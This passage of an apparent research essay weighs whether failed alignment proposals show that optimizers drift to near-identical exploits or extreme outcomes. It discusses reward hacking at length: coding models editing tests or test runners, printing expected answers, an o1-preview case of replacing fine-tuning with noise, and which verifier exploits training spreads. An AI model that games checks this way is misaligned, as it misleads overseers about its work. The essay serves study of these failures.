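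Critics mostly chose which proposals to rebut. Yudkowsky searched Hibbard's articles for a passage to quote, and he and Bostrom invented some of the goals they refuted. But critics sometimes addressed better ideas too. Safety researchers took impact penalties and satisficers seriously, and Yudkowsky had abandoned his own *Creating Friendly AI*.

The failures were also far from independent. If ten proposals all rely on one assumption, and that assumption has a 60% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten fail is 60%, compared with 0.6% if each had an independent 60% chance of failing. Hibbard's 2001 design and his 2004 amendment both rewarded the machine for signs of approval that it could manufacture. Every clause added to the burning-building wish left the Outcome Pump selecting for the mother's distance from the building. A repair that keeps the faulty part will usually fail for the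 same reason as the original, so five failed repairs to one proposal are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

These disasters are all hypothetical. The critics worked out what a superintelligence would do, often by the same reasoning, so a mistake in that reasoning would affect every verdict that relied on it. Hibbard and Loosemore thought they had found such a mistake, and objected that a machine so intelligent would know what people meant. Whoever writes a hypothetical case also decides when it ends. Yudkowsky ended the happiness example when the AI had a new bad plan and the programmers could no longer edit it.

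Past failures are evidence about a new proposal only if it shares the feature that made the old ones fail. A quantilizer doesn't simply take the top-scoring action, so the molecular smileys example doesn't directly apply to it. Hibbard's 2012 formula removed the machine's incentive to change people's standards, but the machine still searched for futures that score well according to a model of people, and that model could be wrong. Like the defeated proposals, most serious ones use an imperfect measure and some process that favors whatever scores well on it. They differ in how imperfect the measure is and how hard the process searches.

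### The defense from a shared mechanism

Defenders of the two claims can accept much of this, because they don't have to rely on the number of failed proposals. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and describes one of them as enough on its own to "kill a lot of naive proposals".

The argument is that developers can't let a model do something lethal and then correct it, so they have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous or in situations where it can do little harm. Its good behavior then has to carry over to very different situations, where it could do enormous harm. Yudkowsky complained that people with naive proposals never describe what training they would do, or on which outputs, to achieve this. If the argument is sound, it applies even to proposals that nobody has made yet. It would also mean that the earlier failures had a common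 cause and so weren't independent.

The same list contains a short version of the claim about patches. A more intelligent system has more options, so problems that didn't appear at lower levels of intelligence may appear, and problems that a first patch suppressed "may recur". Like the Arbital version, this one includes no estimate of how often that happens.

Yudkowsky also limited the conclusion, writing that nothing on the list was impossible in principle and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing ideas to a change in neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid at each unit, which transmitted training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers then adopted a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), which worked far better. Before that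 change, someone counting the failures of deep networks might have concluded that such networks could not work.

By Yudkowsky's own account, the defeat of many proposals doesn't show that no simple solution exists. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a century which ideas worked. His pessimism depends on the further premise that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system will kill everyone. An endless series of patches is a nuisance when people can survive each failure, as they can in ordinary engineering.

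The old hypothetical cases mostly illustrate how simple measures, such as smiles, can go wrong. They give much less reason to think that real systems will search hard enough to find the flaws in a measure, or that fixing each flaw will leave others.

### Would anyone build such a system?

In a comment on the Arbital article about unblocked strategies, Christiano questioned whether developers would build the kind of system it describes. Where Yudkowsky would call something a serious problem, Christiano would tend to say he didn't expect it to be one, because any design that had it would probably be unworkable for many other reasons too. He suggested that they might agree about the design but disagree about what people would do. He thought reasonable people would mostly explore designs that work or that fail for subtle reasons.

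He also suggested, charitably, that AI researchers who dismiss such difficulties may believe that sophisticated AI systems won't be agents with explicitly represented goals, in which case hearing about another way for such agents to fail would only strengthen that belief. On this reading, the defeated proposals are evidence against one family of designs. Christiano's advice went beyond penalty terms. He wrote that designers who want to maximize something they can't explicitly define have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicitly defined thing.

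In reply, Yudkowsky asked whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space. He expected Christiano to answer no and cite "approval agents", a design in which a machine takes the actions its overseer would approve of most. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would also maximize something once someone worked out the design in detail.

Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval is already a kind of maximizing, and a strange action might get a high rating by mistake. The danger grows with the number of actions the machine considers. A machine that compares five suggestions from a person is unlikely to come across a wrongly rated action, but one that searches through every possible sequence of words is very likely to.

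Christiano's doubt that anyone would maximize one thing and penalize bad ways of getting it was also a prediction. Developers now routinely optimize a proxy and patch it, which is close to what he doubted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't target particular bad solutions, but developers also add components to rewards to discourage specific faults, and engineers repair tests and benchmarks after a model exploits them.

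Some of Christiano's claims have held up better. Nobody has tried to write down a formula for human happiness, and the maximizing happens mainly in training. The resulting model is not a program with a utility function and a list of penalties attached.

He had expected people to avoid these designs because they looked doomed, but they work well enough to use. Yudkowsky had worried about this in the article, writing that the incentive to get today's system working now, with no visible problems, won't lead to advanced agents that stay safe after large gains in capability. Current practice bears out his view of what people would build, but it doesn't settle whether the patches will stop working.

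By 2019 Christiano expected patching too. He described a future in which people deal with the gap between their true goals and the proxies for them by noticing problems, improving the proxies and imposing ad hoc restrictions. This works until the systems become too complex for people to manage by reasoning alone, and millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals resist efforts to fix the problem.

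### What trained models learned

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Sixteen years later, a reader commented that this had turned out to work, citing ChessGPT, a language model that plays chess, and Stockfish, a chess program that now uses a neural network trained on board positions. The reader didn't think this affected the essay's main point.

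Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought it did. He replied that the "simple little words" Yudkowsky had mocked turned out to work. He considered the essay's calculation of how many concepts fit the training data irrelevant, because it was too pessimistic about the inductive biases of real networks. He then asked a language model about the tiny molecular smiley, and it didn't make the mistake Yudkowsky had described.

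The chess example is weaker than it looks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, relied heavily on a search through possible moves, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. Chess also has an exact definition of winning, so success there shows that networks can learn a complicated skill but not that they can learn what people value.

The smiley example is closer to the disputed point. One commenter objected that developers had trained the language model to give answers that people rate highly, so Yudkowsky would have expected it to give the right answer. Another answered that "outputs that people rate highly" is also a complicated human category, so if the essay were right, the model should have learned a distorted version of it and produced bizarre text in new situations. A third replied that not knowing what people would rate highly is a lack of ability,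 and that Yudkowsky never predicted this lack in a capable machine.

They could disagree about what the essay predicts because it contains two arguments. The first is that labeled examples will leave a machine with the wrong concept, and the second is that a machine with a perfect concept of smiles would do terrible things to maximize them. Turner's result counts against only the first, because Turner asked the model for a judgment and didn't set it to maximize anything.

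Quintin Pope also used this kind of evidence. He noticed that optimists rarely engaged with the details of Yudkowsky's case, and in 2023 he published a long response, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope thought that how neural networks learn, including how well they pick up human concepts, was a better guide to future AI than analogies with evolution. Yudkowsky offered to answer one point of Pope's choosing, and readers argued over whether that was an adequate reply.

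In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett tried to identify what had become easier. Barnett distinguished an AI that understands human values but lies about them or stays silent, one that can also report the value of any outcome in a form people can read and use, and one that cares about those values. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was on its way to the second ability, and that people at MIRI had once described this as a hard problem in its own right.

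Barnett also predicted that AI systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. Language models do generally carry out simple requests as intended. They can still satisfy a check without following the instruction, as o1-preview did when it replaced fine-tuning with random noise, but that is much milder than flooding a building.

### The replies about knowing and wanting

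Bensinger replied that the point of the cauldron story was that even for a small task, it is hard to rank all possible outcomes so that pursuing the top of the ranking completes the task without serious side effects. The story was never about a machine that misunderstands the word "fill", he said. He added that Yudkowsky used examples as crude as smiles because it is easy to see what hard optimization would do to a simple goal. More complex goals fail too, he said, but people find it harder to see how.

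This explains why the published examples are weak, but it doesn't show that they are representative. The smile example may fail because of the same simplicity that makes it clear. The examples were supposed to help show whether complex goals break down in the same way, so Bensinger's claim needs support from the theory or from experiments.

He conceded that parts of his 2013 essay, which argued that a machine could understand human wishes without adopting them, were confusing or seemed false. One such part suggested that programmers could simply give a machine a utility function they had written themselves.

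Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the story's central device, the Outcome Pump, isn't an AI. In a 2024 comment, he said the essay was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before it can safely be given great power. His rough guess was tens of thousands of bits, where a bit is the most information that one yes-or-no answer can supply. He thought any figure between a hundred and a billion bits would pose roughly the same problem. Marklund and colleagues' formula gives two illustrative results. The smaller, about 2.3 million bits, falls within this range, and the larger is more than a thousand times the range's upper limit.

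Yudkowsky also wrote that the essay doesn't claim that getting the information in is difficult. The essay leaves open that people might do it by typing in some 13,000 yes-or-no answers. On this reading, the story shows why a short written wish fails and why adding a few clauses doesn't help much. It gives no reason to expect the same failures from a system that learns thousands of human judgments. To expect them, one would need a separate argument that training won't put those judgments into the system's preferences.

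Yudkowsky does believe this is the hard part. In reply to Barnett, he compared the ability to predict human judgments to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. They would be a real part of the machine if anyone could build one, but making them smoother doesn't bring it much closer.

Critics answered that language models do more than predict what people want. A model trained to follow instructions usually carries them out as the user intended. One critic admitted that there were exceptions, such as the tendency Gwern had noticed for models to write rhyming poems when asked for poems that don't rhyme. These may well be minor cases in which a model can predict what the user wants but doesn't do it.

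Another commenter thought the problem had changed since Bensinger's 2013 argument, which assumed that programmers would set an AI's goals before it understood what people value. Language models came to understand much of this while still weak, so developers can use that understanding in training. The commenter warned that a model could still learn to behave correctly for different reasons, including deception and indifference as well as real concern.

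Defenders of MIRI's view also asked what a machine's judgment adds, since developers could always have asked a person. One compared consulting a machine to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. But unlike a person on the phone, a language model can work inside an AI system, see everything relevant to a decision and answer as fast as the system acts. These advantages make its judgments easier to obtain, but they don't make them more accurate.

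### Judging a case and surviving a search

Soares rejected Barnett's standard, which was judgment about as good as an ordinary person's. He said ordinary people can't single out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", at least not directly or in a form that developers could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. A person who can tell good outcomes from bad ones in almost every case they meet might still approve something terrible if a machine searched billions of cases for the one they rated highest.

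He did think sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by having a machine refer to some process for working out what people want. But he thought referring to a language model's picture of a person would probably give much worse results than referring to a careful person, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could grow into large differences in the final goal.

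One example came from a method that trains two neural networks against each other to produce pictures of faces. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from photographs. A trained generator can produce convincing faces, which suggests that it hasn't left out anything important about them. But it produces typical faces, and finding the most face-like image would require searching for the picture that the discriminator scores highest. A commenter who hadn't tried this predicted that the picture would look weird and inhuman. They also predicted that the generator would drift toward strange images if it kept training after the discriminator stopped.

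Another commenter agreed that building a classifier that withstands a deliberate search for its mistakes is very hard, but questioned whether alignment requires one. If an AI produces plans the way an image generator produces faces, its plans may stay close to the good ones it learned from. A classifier's rare mistakes would then matter much less, because nothing would be searching for them.

The disagreement over human concepts therefore leads back to the question Yudkowsky put to Christiano. Good concepts reduce the number of mistakes in a measure, and they help most when a system uses them to recognize or imitate good behavior. But when an optimizer takes the maximum over a rich space, one remaining mistake may be enough to produce a bad result.

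### Turner's objection to graders

In 2022 Turner argued that the design of many safety proposals creates this problem. In these proposals, an "actor" suggests plans, a "grader" evaluates them, and the designers try to make the actor care only about getting high grades. The grader might be a model of an intelligent person who estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor would then want high estimates rather than diamonds, even if the modeled person truly wants diamonds.

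Suppose one plan would produce 1,000 diamonds, and the grader estimates this correctly. Another would produce none, but its description exploits a flaw in the grader, which estimates a million. The actor will choose the second plan even if it knows about the flaw, because it wants a high estimate. An agent that wanted diamonds and knew about the flaw would choose the first plan. It would also have a reason to avoid thinking in ways that might mislead it about diamonds.

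Turner concluded that designers should not build a system that searches for plans a grader will rate highly and then try to make the grader perfect. If he was right, many of the defeated proposals failed because they used this design, and their failure is weak evidence about agents that acquire values in some other way. Turner's argument resembles Christiano's view of explicit goals, but it also applies when the grader is a learned model that represents human concepts very well.

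Critics replied that Turner had moved the difficulty to training, where an agent may acquire the wrong values. A powerful agent with slightly wrong values could be as dangerous as one that deceives its grader. Showing that one design is safer would require comparing how likely each is to go wrong. Another critic pointed out that the agent itself decides what counts as being misled, so a plan that its programmers would regard as exploiting a flaw in its values might seem to the agent like a brilliant new idea.

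Turner objected that these critics asked how developers would give an agent the right values but not how they would build a sound grader and an actor that cared about it. The complaint was fair, but it solved neither problem. He identifies one way for an agent to avoid edge instantiation, which is to care about something in the world and use its intelligence to protect its own judgment, but he doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

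In current training the verifier is the grader, but Turner doubts that this produces models that pursue high scores as a goal. A model that has learned to rewrite its tests may have a habit that training rewarded, without having reward as a general goal. Both claims could still be true of the training procedure. When developers patch a verifier, training favors whatever now scores well, which may be a close substitute for the old exploit whether or not the model has high scores as a goal. The model's behavior in new situations depends much more on the goals it learned.

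### Which premises remained in dispute

Neither side now defends a plan to maximize happiness and forbid the bad methods one at a time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger argue that good behavior in a weak system doesn't show what a much stronger one will pursue. They don't claim that a highly capable AI would fail to understand what people meant.

Christiano disputed how soon good behavior would break down. In a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, he suggested that animal breeding was a better analogy for training than natural selection. He thought that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the range of current human behavior. If the most capable of the friendly ones kept running the program carefully, he thought, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025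 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, complained that MIRI still had no clear answer to this. One weakness of the analogy is that breeders start with animals whose minds already resemble ours in many ways.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized the same book for relying on vague theoretical arguments, long parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They had a stake in the dispute, since critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. But their complaint applies to much of the case built on defeated proposals, which relied on examples of hypothetical machines. A parable can show that an outcome is possible and make an argument easier to follow, but adding more parables doesn't show that the outcome is any more likely.

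A defender of the MIRI position answered the general worry about evidence by comparing alignment to computer security. The defender argued that developers should have to show that their training data settles every aspect of behavior that matters, and that critics shouldn't have to predict the next failure. Language models keep misbehaving in new ways, and the defender thought this showed how far developers were from meeting that standard. The standard is reasonable for deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but it is a poor way to decide whether a general claim about optimizers is true, because the claim would stand by default however many patches worked.

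Barnett has pressed for a testable claim. In one exchange, an opponent argued that GPT-4's values might be slightly wrong in ways that would appear only if its intelligence increased dramatically. Barnett agreed that this was plausible, but predicted that models would become significantly more agentic over the next few years and remain about as willing to accept correction, at least with 10 to 1,000 times more computing power. The opponent doubted that existing methods would keep much more agentic systems correctable, and wasn't sure the two disagreed about anything people could observe before it was too late.

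Replying to Yudkowsky in 2024, Barnett allowed that the old arguments might have been meant only for systems far more capable than GPT-4, in which case GPT-4's good behavior would not contradict them. He asked at what level of capability the problems should start, and whether either of two observations would count against Yudkowsky's theory. The first was a model that is about as good as the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, follows instructions as intended, and lets people modify it or shut it down. The second was a world in which shops sell strawberries that are identical down to their cells, made with nanotechnology that came from AI-driven research, and everyone is still alive.

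## What each claim predicts, and what would count against it

Barnett's question about what would count against Yudkowsky's theory is hard to answer for either claim as currently stated, because a maximizer denied its best option always takes the next best, and almost any failure can look extreme in hindsight. A critic can therefore object that both claims describe failures afterwards but rule nothing out beforehand.

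Neither claim can be tested until someone makes it more specific. Nearest unblocked strategy needs a measure of nearness that doesn't depend on what the optimizer did next, and a prediction of how often the next strategy will be near the blocked one. Without that predicted rate, no successful patch contradicts Arbital's statement that the next-best option "may be" very similar. Edge instantiation needs a list of features and their ordinary ranges, written down before the optimization begins.

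### Three meanings of "nearest"

In the same Arbital sentence, the next-best option is also the one most similar to the blocked option. A later passage describes a search that "may happen upon" a similar option, so how easily the search finds an option matters too. The next-best option, the most similar one and the easiest one to find can be three different strategies.

Suppose a coding model used to raise its score by editing its tests, until its developers blocked this. Strategy B edits the program that runs the tests, which is very similar to the blocked strategy. Strategy C finds the expected answers and prints them, which is quite different. An exploit's exposure is how often the model tries it multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it.

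| Strategy | Score when accepted | Share of attempts | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests (blocked) | 100 | 0% | Never | 0 |
| B: edit the test runner | 97 | 3% | 90% | 0.027 |
| C: print the answers | 99 | 0.1% | Always | 0.001 |
| Honest work | 60 | 96.9% | Always | Not an exploit |

C has the next-highest score. Its lead over B grows if a rejected attempt scores zero, since B then averages 87.3. B is the most similar strategy and the easiest to reach, with 27 times the exposure of C.

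An optimizer that could compare every option would choose C immediately, but reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. In a batch of 256 attempts, the verifier would accept about seven examples of B, while C would appear roughly once in four batches. Suppose, as an idealization, that each training step multiplies a strategy's frequency by *e*^(average score/100) and then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. B overtakes honest work at step 13, and C overtakes B at step 30. Ease of reach therefore predicts which exploit the developers see first, and score predicts where training ends up if they don't intervene and the model happens to try C.

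If the model tried B in 0.05% of attempts instead of 3%, B's exposure would fall to 0.00045, less than half of C's. This could happen if the training that discouraged editing the tests also discouraged close copies of that strategy. B would still be the most similar strategy, but C would now be the easiest to reach and the next in score. A switch to C would therefore count against the claim if "nearest" means most similar, but in favor of it if "nearest" means easiest to reach or next in score.

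Score and similarity predict the same next strategy only where similar strategies have similar scores. Suppose the blocked strategy scores 100 and, on some measure of distance, scores never change by more than 3 points per unit. A copy one unit away must then score at least 97. But a strategy ten units away could still score 99, so agreement also requires that no distant strategy outscore the close copies. Many verifiers don't meet the first condition. If one wrong character in a file path makes an exploit fail, two almost identical strategies can have the best and worst possible scores. When a verifier only passes or fails an output, all accepted exploits tie, so "next in score" doesn't predict which one comes next.

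"Nearest" fits current training best when it means easiest to reach. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a systematic verifier error exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude that whether an error is exploitable matters more for the outcome than how often the verifier errs.

Two exploits that start with the same exposure may not be equally likely to spread, so exposure is only a rough measure. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) adds a quantity called conditional advantage. It is the average amount by which a perfect verifier would rate outputs containing a trigger, such as a keyword the imperfect verifier wrongly rewards, above or below other attempts at the same problem. A rare trigger can spread along with correct answers if it tends to accompany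 them, but it tends to die out if it accompanies wrong ones.

Chance also affects when reward hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks, and they found that it varied between repeated runs of the same training recipe. A prediction about which exploit comes next should therefore give odds over many runs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates how soon a model discovers an exploit from how far it then takes it, and ease of reach is about the discovery.

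### Predictions about blocked strategies

Four measurable quantities bear on nearest unblocked strategy, and each has a rival prediction.

| Quantity | The claim's prediction | Rival prediction | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence: the share of patches after which a new exploit appears | High in rich domains, near zero where designers can check every option | The model generalizes the patch and returns to honest work | Low recurrence across many rich domains while optimization continues as hard as before |
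| Similarity of the new exploit to the old one | Higher than in comparison runs without that patch | The next exploit is unrelated | Similarity no higher than in the comparison runs |
| Patches needed until nobody finds an exploit | The number keeps growing as the strategy space widens | A finite set of patches suffices | The number levels off, and stays level after the strategy space widens |
| Effect of a more capable optimizer | Patches that stop a weak optimizer fail against a stronger one | Stronger models generalize patches better, or the patches simply hold | Recurrence flat or falling over several large gains in capability |

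To measure recurrence, experimenters have to decide beforehand what counts as a new exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) has a workable rule. Every ten training steps, the model answers each of 100 problems twice, and an exploit has taken hold if its share of those answers is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks. Comparing against the starting level keeps the verifier's existing mistakes from counting as hacks.

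The experimenters also need to run the model without the patch, to check whether it would have found the second exploit anyway. And they should count all the bad behavior together. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an intervention against reward hacking came with a small rise in a related category, shortcuts that the judge labeled heuristic. Counting each episode once showed that the two categories combined had still fallen, so the intervention had not just replaced one with the other.

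The verifier itself can't reveal recurrence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Such a verifier gives the same rewards whether the answers it accepts are all correct or some are wrong, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record in both cases. No monitor with access only to that record can distinguish the two cases, however complete the record is.

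A test therefore needs a separate measure of true value. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses a fuller set of tests that the model's ordinary training does not use. A program counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the training tests and below 0.1 on the full set.

Their experiments also test the rival view that the model has generalized from a patch to avoiding exploits in general. They take a model that already hacks, train it on the full tests until it mostly stops, then restore the faulty tests. If the model had lost the tendency, it should take about as long to start hacking as it did the first time. It started again much sooner, so a low rate of hacking under a good verifier doesn't show that the model has learned to avoid exploits in general.

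Testing whether the next exploit resembles the blocked one requires a baseline as well as a measure of similarity. Suppose 80% of the exploits a model finds in some setting involve editing files. After developers block one kind of file editing, the next exploit will involve editing files 80% of the time even if the patch has no influence on it. Developers can compare these runs with runs in which they block something unrelated. If the next exploit involves file editing just as often in those runs, similarity to the blocked exploit doesn't explain why the model edits files again.

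The answer may also depend on whether the measure compares wording or mechanism. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, have models write strategies for simulated regulations and turn each loophole the models exploit into a new rule. A second model compares mechanisms by judging whether a strategy exploits the same weakness that a given historical amendment closed. It agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. In longer runs, some strategies adapted to the wording of the new rules but kept the old mechanism, so a measure based on wording would have overstated their distance from the earlier strategies.

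Some experiments can test recurrence but not nearness. Beigi and colleagues' coding tests contain three families of exploit, and in some runs the researchers block two of them. Any hacking that continues has to use the third, however similar it is to the blocked ones. A test of nearness must leave at least two exploits open, as in the worked example, and measure similarity and exposure before the block. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* makes a related comparison by training models to use two loopholes, one that the model produces more often and one that the judge wrongly accepts more often. A small extension of this setup could compare an exploit that is similar to the blocked one but rarely tried with one that is different but common.

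The number of patches is harder to measure, because "no exploit" only means that nobody found one. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, run a loop of up to 15 rounds in which one model attacks a verifier and another repairs it. They then give each test attacker three attempts at a task. Three failures in independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures. Averages over a hundred tasks are much more precise, but they don't show that any particular task has no exploits left. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) likewise warns that a rate of zero in its own measurements means zero on the cases it generated.

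Attempts may not be independent either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that had hacked once in a series of games almost always hacked again, so ten hacks in one series are closer to one observation than to ten.

A patch count also means little without checking that the verifier still accepts honest solutions, since a verifier that rejects everything has no exploits. Zeng and colleagues accept a repair only if known correct solutions still pass and a fresh model can still solve the task. When they dropped these checks, the verifier became somewhat harder to cheat, but the rate of honest success fell by about 20 percentage points.

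Liu and colleagues use two other measures that could replace a simple count: the smallest number of independent rules needed to close a loophole, and the number of loopholes that remain after five rounds against the same growing set of rules. One loophole that takes several independent rules to close fits Arbital's description better than several loopholes that each take one.

Zeng and colleagues' setup also suits the prediction about capability, because weaker models make the repairs and stronger ones test them. But the researchers tell the attacking model in the loop to earn the reward without doing the task. A successful attack shows that a way to do this exists. Whether training would teach a model to use it depends on exposure, so a system could fail this test and still show little recurrence in ordinary use.

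The rival predictions have some support. In *Gaia2* (2026), a model learned to overwhelm an AI judge by filling its answers with increasingly complex code, and adding a single check on style fixed the problem. A defender of nearest unblocked strategy has to specify how many such cases would refute the claim.

### Predictions about extremes

Edge instantiation makes two predictions, one about value and one about form. The first is that the proxy score should diverge from the true value as optimization increases, whether through more training, more candidates or a stricter cutoff, and that the true value should eventually fall.

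A widening gap is weaker evidence than a fall. Moya and colleagues make the difference exact. Let *p* be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong, so the share of correct outputs is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If *q* rises from 0.10 to 0.20, correct outputs go from 45% to 48%, so hacking has doubled as a share of accepted work and the model is still more useful than before. If *q* rises to 0.30 instead, they fall to 42%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

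*p* × (rate of increase in *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase in *p*).

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates improvement from exploitation in another way. Its training verifier gives a model credit for each item on a checklist. The exploitation rate is the share of credit gained since training began that a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejects.

The rival prediction is that the true value keeps rising with the proxy, or levels off without falling. Egashira and colleagues call the second pattern a plateau, as distinct from a collapse, and produced both plateaus and collapses by changing which word a faulty verifier rewarded. The claim would be doubtful if true value kept rising over a wide range of optimization in rich domains, even with proxies that leave out things people value. One such result wouldn't be enough, because true value can rise for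 a long time before it falls, as it did in the square-root example.

Confirming edge instantiation requires showing both that true value falls and that features the proxy doesn't measure move toward their limits. A fall in true value isn't enough, because ordinary-looking outputs can also be bad. Suppose developers reward a model for making a program faster. Storing answers in advance saves time, so memory use should climb. If ordinary solutions use 2 gigabytes on a machine with 64, and the optimized one uses 60, memory use has gone (60 − 2)/(64 − 2), or about 94%, of the way to its limit.

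The length of the variable names should not change much, because it has no effect on speed, so it is a useful control. Russell's observation concerns neglected variables that the optimizer can trade for a higher score, so a test should include both variables of this kind and variables that can't be traded. If both kinds change equally, something other than the trade is causing the change.

Naming the features beforehand matters because an experimenter who looks for oddities after seeing the result will usually find one, even in an ordinary solution. If the experimenter checks 20 unrelated features, and counts a feature as extreme when its value is among the most extreme 5% of values found in ordinary solutions, then an ordinary solution has a 64% chance of being extreme in at least one feature.

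The rival prediction about form is that unmeasured features stay within their ordinary range, perhaps because a trained model keeps producing variations on the solutions it learned from. If the tradable features stayed in that range as optimization increased, or moved no further than the controls, the claim would fail for that kind of optimizer. The claim is also that people wouldn't recognize the result as what they meant, which has to be measured separately. The people who set the goal could judge the winning solutions mixed in with ordinary ones, without knowing the scores. An extreme solution that they happily accept is harmless, and a run of these would show that hard optimization selects extreme solutions but not unintended ones.

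### What today's systems can test

Parts of both claims concern only systems more capable than today's. In Arbital's happiness example, the last plan succeeds because the AI can by then resist being edited, and nobody can test that safely. Molecular smiley faces require technology that doesn't exist. Present tests provide almost no evidence about how bad such outcomes would be or whether people could recover from them.

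The mechanism behind them is easier to test. Arbital predicts that the problem will recur each time the strategy space widens after a patch. Experimenters can patch a verifier until a model finds no more exploits, then widen the space by giving the same model more time, new tools or access to more files, and see whether exploits return. Using the same model matters because a newer one may cheat less as a result of training, even though it could find more exploits if it tried.

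A defender of the claims can count recurring exploits in tests on current systems as support, and explain their absence by saying that the systems were too weak. That explanation is legitimate only if the defender has already said how the results should change with capability. If the defender predicted that exploits would recur more often as systems became more capable, several generations of flat or falling rates would count against the claim, though they couldn't rule out a sudden change later. Critics can likewise blame a recurrence on a badly made verifier, so recurrence against carefully repaired verifiers is more informative than recurrence after a single hasty fix.

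Edge instantiation is also hard to test because it is a claim about the highest-ranked option, and current training stops well short of finding it. Experimenters can compute the exact maximum in a small artificial setting and check whether it is extreme, but a setting small enough for that is not a rich domain. In rich domains, they can only follow the trend as optimization increases.

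## Experiments on what happens after an exploit is blocked

### Rule changes before language models

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament for a naval wargame set in space. Players designed a fleet within a fixed budget and a long set of rules, and Lenat's program Eurisko searched for good designs by simulating battles. It chose mostly slow, heavily armored ships. Experienced players thought the fleet was absurd, but it won. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again.

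In a 1983 paper on Eurisko, Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and the program about 40%. He had regularly reviewed its results, discarding rules of thumb he considered invalid and rewarding the ones he liked. Lenat and Eurisko therefore found the way around the new rules together, and the case provides no measure of how similar the two winning strategies were.

Drug regulation provides a longer series of substitutions, which looks much like the one in Arbital's happiness example. In March 2011 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) placed emergency controls on five synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made compounds that act like the main drug in cannabis. In 2012 Congress banned several chemical classes of them. The DEA then used its emergency powers on three more compounds in 2013, four in 2014 and three in 2015. It can use those powers only on substances that no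 earlier ban covers, so each order applied to substitutes that the previous rules had missed.

A broader ban may lead to substitutes that are less chemically similar to the banned drugs. In 2018 the DEA controlled all substances closely related in structure to the opioid fentanyl, and in 2020 it controlled isotonitazene, an opioid from a different chemical family. But regulators write a new order only when a substitute appears, so the orders don't show how often a ban works without one appearing. They also don't show that a ban brought a particular compound onto the market, since some compounds might have appeared anyway.

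*Trial without Error*, a 2017 paper by William Saunders, Girish Sastry and colleagues, reports an early case with a modern learning agent. In the video game Road Runner, the agent could score more by dying on purpose and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. A person blocked the moves that led to such deaths, and the researchers trained a program called a blocker to imitate the person. Where the blocker failed, the agent could find new forms of the exploit. These were close substitutes, because each still traded a life for another turn at the easy first level. But the agent was exploiting gaps that the block had from the start, so the case doesn't show what an optimizer does when a block works.

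### Simulated laws that grow with each loophole

Liu and colleagues built the closest experimental counterpart to the happiness example, a set of 72 simulated rule systems called SocioHack. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, on subjects such as airline tickets, drug patents and bankruptcy, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Twenty are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the other 20 are versions of those set in fictional worlds. A language model reads the rules, the scoring and all patches so far, then writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model identifies the actions in the plan and judges how well they turn out for the person following it. After each round of training, new rules close every loophole that worked.

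The reward favors finding loopholes, although nobody tells the model to look for them. A plan that violates a patch earns 0. A compliant plan earns 0.5 plus its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, among the compliant plans in its batch, or 1 plus that rank if it also beats the best outcome score so far. An old exploit therefore earns nothing once a patch covers it, while a new strategy that complies with every patch and sets a record can earn up to 2. Given this reward, we should expect training to produce new patch-compliant strategies, so the experiment is more informative about which strategies the model found than about whether it would find any.

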